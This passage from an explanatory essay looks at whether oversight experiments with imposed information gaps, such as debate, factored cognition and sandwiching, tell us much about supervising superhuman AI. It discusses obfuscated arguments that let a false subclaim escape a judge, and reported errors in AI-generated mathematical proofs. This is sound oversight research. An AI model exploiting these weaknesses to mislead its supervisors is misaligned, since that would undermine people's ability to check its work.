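A strong model with an imposed reading limit might still get 99.9% of the steps right, because each step is easy for it. A person checking the steps of an argument in an unfamiliar field might get 98% right, and the same division of the work would then usually fail at some step.

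If a method succeeds when the supervisor lacks only information, the result therefore shows that the method can deliver missing information to a capable reader. If the real supervisor is also worse at reasoning, the measured accuracy is probably too high. Some methods may not work at all below a certain level of ability. Shah and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that debate helps only judges above some minimum ability, which is a reason to run experiments with people.

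### Problems that don't come in pieces

Unlike a story, a problem that nobody has solved doesn't come with ready-made pieces. Software can cut a story every 1,000 tokens and every worker still gets a readable piece, though the cuts may separate related passages.

Some problems can be split into steps only after someone has found the main idea, which is most of the work in Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. If you multiply together all the primes in any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. But every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the list must be missing at least one prime. Three workers could check these steps separately, but a coordinator who hadn't thought of multiplying the primes and adding 1 would have no such steps to assign.

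Hard thinking also tends to alternate between asking and answering, because each answer suggests a better question. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed percentage. A worker with time for 20 answers worth 10% each multiplies their understanding by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Someone who spends months on the problem and finds 500 smaller answers worth 1% each multiplies it by 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. More workers can make up the difference only if each can write down what they have understood in a form the next one can use.

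Debate partly avoids this problem because the strong model works out how to divide the task. Suppose every claim rests on ten subclaims and an argument has six levels below the main claim, giving a million claims at the bottom. The debaters choose which claim to dispute at each level, so the judge follows only one path of six steps.

However, this works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. Shah and colleagues describe "obfuscated arguments", in which one of the subclaims is false but neither debater knows which. If there are 100 subclaims, an honest debater who has to guess picks the false one 1% of the time.

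Results about combining reports are therefore most relevant to tasks where the material already has usable parts, as in a long record, a large program or a finished proof. They provide little evidence that workers could find a proof or a plan.

### Whether difficult thinking divides in general

In its factored cognition project, Ought studies whether workers who don't know the overall task can solve difficult problems together. If they usually can, it matters less that stories are easy to cut up.

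The main objection is that people have been dividing intellectual work for a long time, and often do it badly. Ten engineers can design a product that none of them could design alone, but they constantly explain their parts to one another, until much of their knowledge overlaps. They need that overlap because a fault in a sensor, for example, is sometimes easiest to fix by changing the software, and someone has to understand both to see that. Giving the same work to 100 people with a tenth of the time each would probably ruin the project.

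Critics make a similar argument about sandwiching. A business owner who knows what a contract should achieve can hire a lawyer who knows how to write one, but an owner who is also a lawyer would usually get a better contract. Companies would profit from closing this gap but haven't found a general way to do it.

Ought's relay programming experiment seems to fit the objection. Each participant worked on a programming puzzle for a few minutes and left notes for the next person. According to one second-hand account, participants spent much of their time catching up on the notes and repeated one another's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone.

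Another objection is that even if every worker is honest, some reports in a tree with thousands of workers will be wrong but convincing. Workers who choose which findings to pass on will tend to prefer the convincing ones, so the final answer may contain the most persuasive mistakes.

Defenders of decomposition have several replies:

- **Shared goals.** Copies of one model don't compete for promotion or credit, and economists often attribute the inefficiency of organisations to conflicting interests. Critics respond that small firms in which everyone wants the same thing also have trouble coordinating, because it is hard to know what someone else's work requires.
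- **Shared procedures.** Every employee has to learn a complicated procedure separately, but training one model teaches all its copies. Critics accept that this is a real difference and say researchers should test how much it helps. Sandlund's training is a small example, since untrained models used the same tools badly.
- **Scale.** If each worker can ask two others and the process continues for 100 levels, the tree approximates an organisation of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which might use methods that no company can. Critics see no reason to expect this, because organisations don't generally coordinate better as they grow.
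- **Existing successes.** Small teams do often outperform individuals, and production lines divide work very well. Critics agree that some tasks divide. They object to relying on it for AI safety as a whole, where a single subproblem that doesn't divide could spoil the result.

The objection is strong against the claim that difficult thinking in general can be divided into smaller tasks, but weaker against a claim about a particular kind of task, such as finding contradictions in a long record, because a researcher can test that claim directly. Experience with human organisations is also only indirect evidence about models that can read thousands of tokens in seconds and ask as many follow-up questions as the budget allows.

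### Losing the answer key

In a story experiment, the researcher can let one model read the whole text and score its answers against an answer key, but a task beyond human ability has neither a whole-text score nor a key.

Researchers use the answer key not only to compute the final score but also to choose the chunk size, the length of the reports and, as Ought did, the rule for accepting an answer. A supervisor without a key can't tune a method this way, so a result is most likely to carry over if the researcher fixed the method's settings beforehand, using different questions.

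The experimenter also decides how many of the claims are true. Under its best rule, Ought's procedure accepted about 42% of true claims and 4% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, about 91% of those it accepts will be true:

0.5 × 0.42 ÷ (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.04) ≈ 0.91

If only a tenth are true, the same procedure does much worse:

0.1 × 0.42 ÷ (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 0.54

A supervisor who doesn't know how often the AI system is right can't tell which of these situations applies. The 4% is very uncertain because it comes from one mistake in 25 claims, and the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

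The comparison between methods carries over to tasks beyond human ability, but the accuracy figure doesn't. If debate misleads judges less often than consultancy at every mix of true and false claims, a supervisor has some reason to prefer debate even without knowing the mix.

### Do failures carry over better than successes?

An imposed gap is easier to close than a real one in most of these ways. The evidence can be quoted, the readers reason well, and the text is easy to cut. A method that fails even under these conditions seems unlikely to work on harder tasks, so failures should be more informative than successes.

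This is right only if the experiment gave the limited party everything a real supervisor would have. Ought's experiment didn't, and the method failed on a false claim about high-school activists because the participants couldn't search the review. A real supervisor who doubted the claim could easily search for the activists' ages and find the remark that one was a college graduate.

Time limits can have the same effect. Before anyone had played Ought's relay game, one researcher predicted that ten-minute turns would be nearly hopeless for a hard puzzle, because explaining an idea takes a long time. He later said that 30-minute turns would have made him significantly more optimistic. If he is right, the failure is stronger evidence about short turns than about dividing up the work.

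Failures have also depended on the participants. Debate didn't help human judges in the two studies by Parrish and colleagues, but it did in later studies with stronger debaters and verified quotations.

Before treating a failure as general, a researcher should list what the limit took away and mark what a real supervisor would still have, such as a search tool, a calculator, a week of time or the chance to run an experiment. The researcher should then restore the marked items one at a time. If accuracy recovers, the limit caused the original failure. If the method still fails with all of them restored and with practised workers, that is good evidence that it would fail on harder tasks of the same kind.

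### Experiments that support a stronger inference

Testing several limits lets the researcher record a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose a model scores 76%, 80% and 84% on QuALITY stories of average length when each call can read 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. These made-up scores rise by four points each time the limit doubles. An average story is about 2.6 times as long as the 2,000-token limit, so reaching the whole story takes another 1.4 doublings, and the trend predicts a score of about 89.5% without any limit.

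The researcher should record this prediction before lifting the limit. A score near 90% would support the trend, while a score of 95% would suggest that the divided set-up causes a loss of accuracy that doesn't shrink as the limit loosens. The same trend predicts about 68% at a ratio of 40, which the researcher could test on novels with similar questions. If both predictions hold, it is more reasonable to extend the curve to texts that are too long to read whole, although the curve still describes only limits on reading.

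Experimenters can also create a gap in ability, rather than information, between debater and judge by giving everyone the whole text and varying the judge. Carro and colleagues used the same debater throughout their study, so any difference in the size of the gap came from the judges. With enough judges, a researcher could measure how the benefit of debate changes as the gap widens, predict the result for a weaker judge and then test that prediction.

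A combined experiment would show how the two gaps interact:

| | Judge sees the text | Text hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge as able as the expert** | No imposed gap | Information gap |
| **Weaker judge** | Ability gap | Both gaps |

A real supervisor of a superhuman system would probably be in the bottom-right cell, because the system would have read more and reasoned better than the supervisor. If debate helps in the top-right cell but not in the bottom-right one, its success with able judges doesn't carry over to supervising such a system.

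Shah and colleagues also point out that an easy task can be solved with ordinary human ratings, so a better method has nothing to add, while a very hard task may be too difficult for current models to learn from. They plan to combine experiments with mathematical work on debate. A proof can show that, under stated assumptions, honesty is a winning strategy whatever the debaters' ability, but someone still has to check whether real judges and debaters meet those assumptions.

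Supervisors can also judge work before the answer arrives. First Proof, a set of ten research-level mathematics problems, comes close to this. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the experts who wrote the problems had already solved them, but correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct, and that experts had rejected one it had been confident about.

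To test supervision with such problems, a researcher would have non-specialists judge each proof with and without the method, record their verdicts, and later compare them with the experts'. The problems would be hard for these supervisors but not beyond human ability. Ten problems are also far too few, since five correct verdicts out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 19% to 81%.

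### 722 manuscripts without an answer key

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. An average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

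The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problems in internal audits, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

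The sign error shows a risk of dividing the checking among people. Someone who received only one of the two dependent manuscripts and took the borrowed construction as given could have approved every step in that manuscript. Three withdrawals out of 722 don't mean the error rate is 0.4%, because nobody has independently checked most of the others.

OpenAI also released proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. This is an ideal case for decomposition because the steps are tiny and neither fatigue nor persuasion can affect the checker. People then only have to check that the formal statement and definitions match the claimed result.

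In October, OpenAI announced a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the proof in November after checking that its formal version, about a million lines of code, addressed the right problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

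The remaining human step can still go wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion and found that the Lean proof didn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version contains a solution, so Lean probably verified a correct proof, but not the one in the paper. Lean also can't help with an alloy, a business plan or a claim that a model is safe to deploy unless someone can first state the question formally.

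Among the 722 manuscripts, several things remain unverified:

- **Correctness.** By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 don't. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.
- **Endorsement.** Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them, which fits better with the later corrections.
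- **How the model found them.** OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. It hasn't released the prompts or the model, so nobody outside the company can repeat the work.
- **Value.** Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more enthusiastic and has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas, if they come to understand them.

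A random audit would give a better estimate of the error rate than waiting for readers to find mistakes. If experts checked 60 randomly chosen results that had no Lean proof and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such results were wrong.

But the auditors may be unable to understand some papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. The audit would have to count such papers as unknown, because leaving them out would limit the error rate to results that people can still check.
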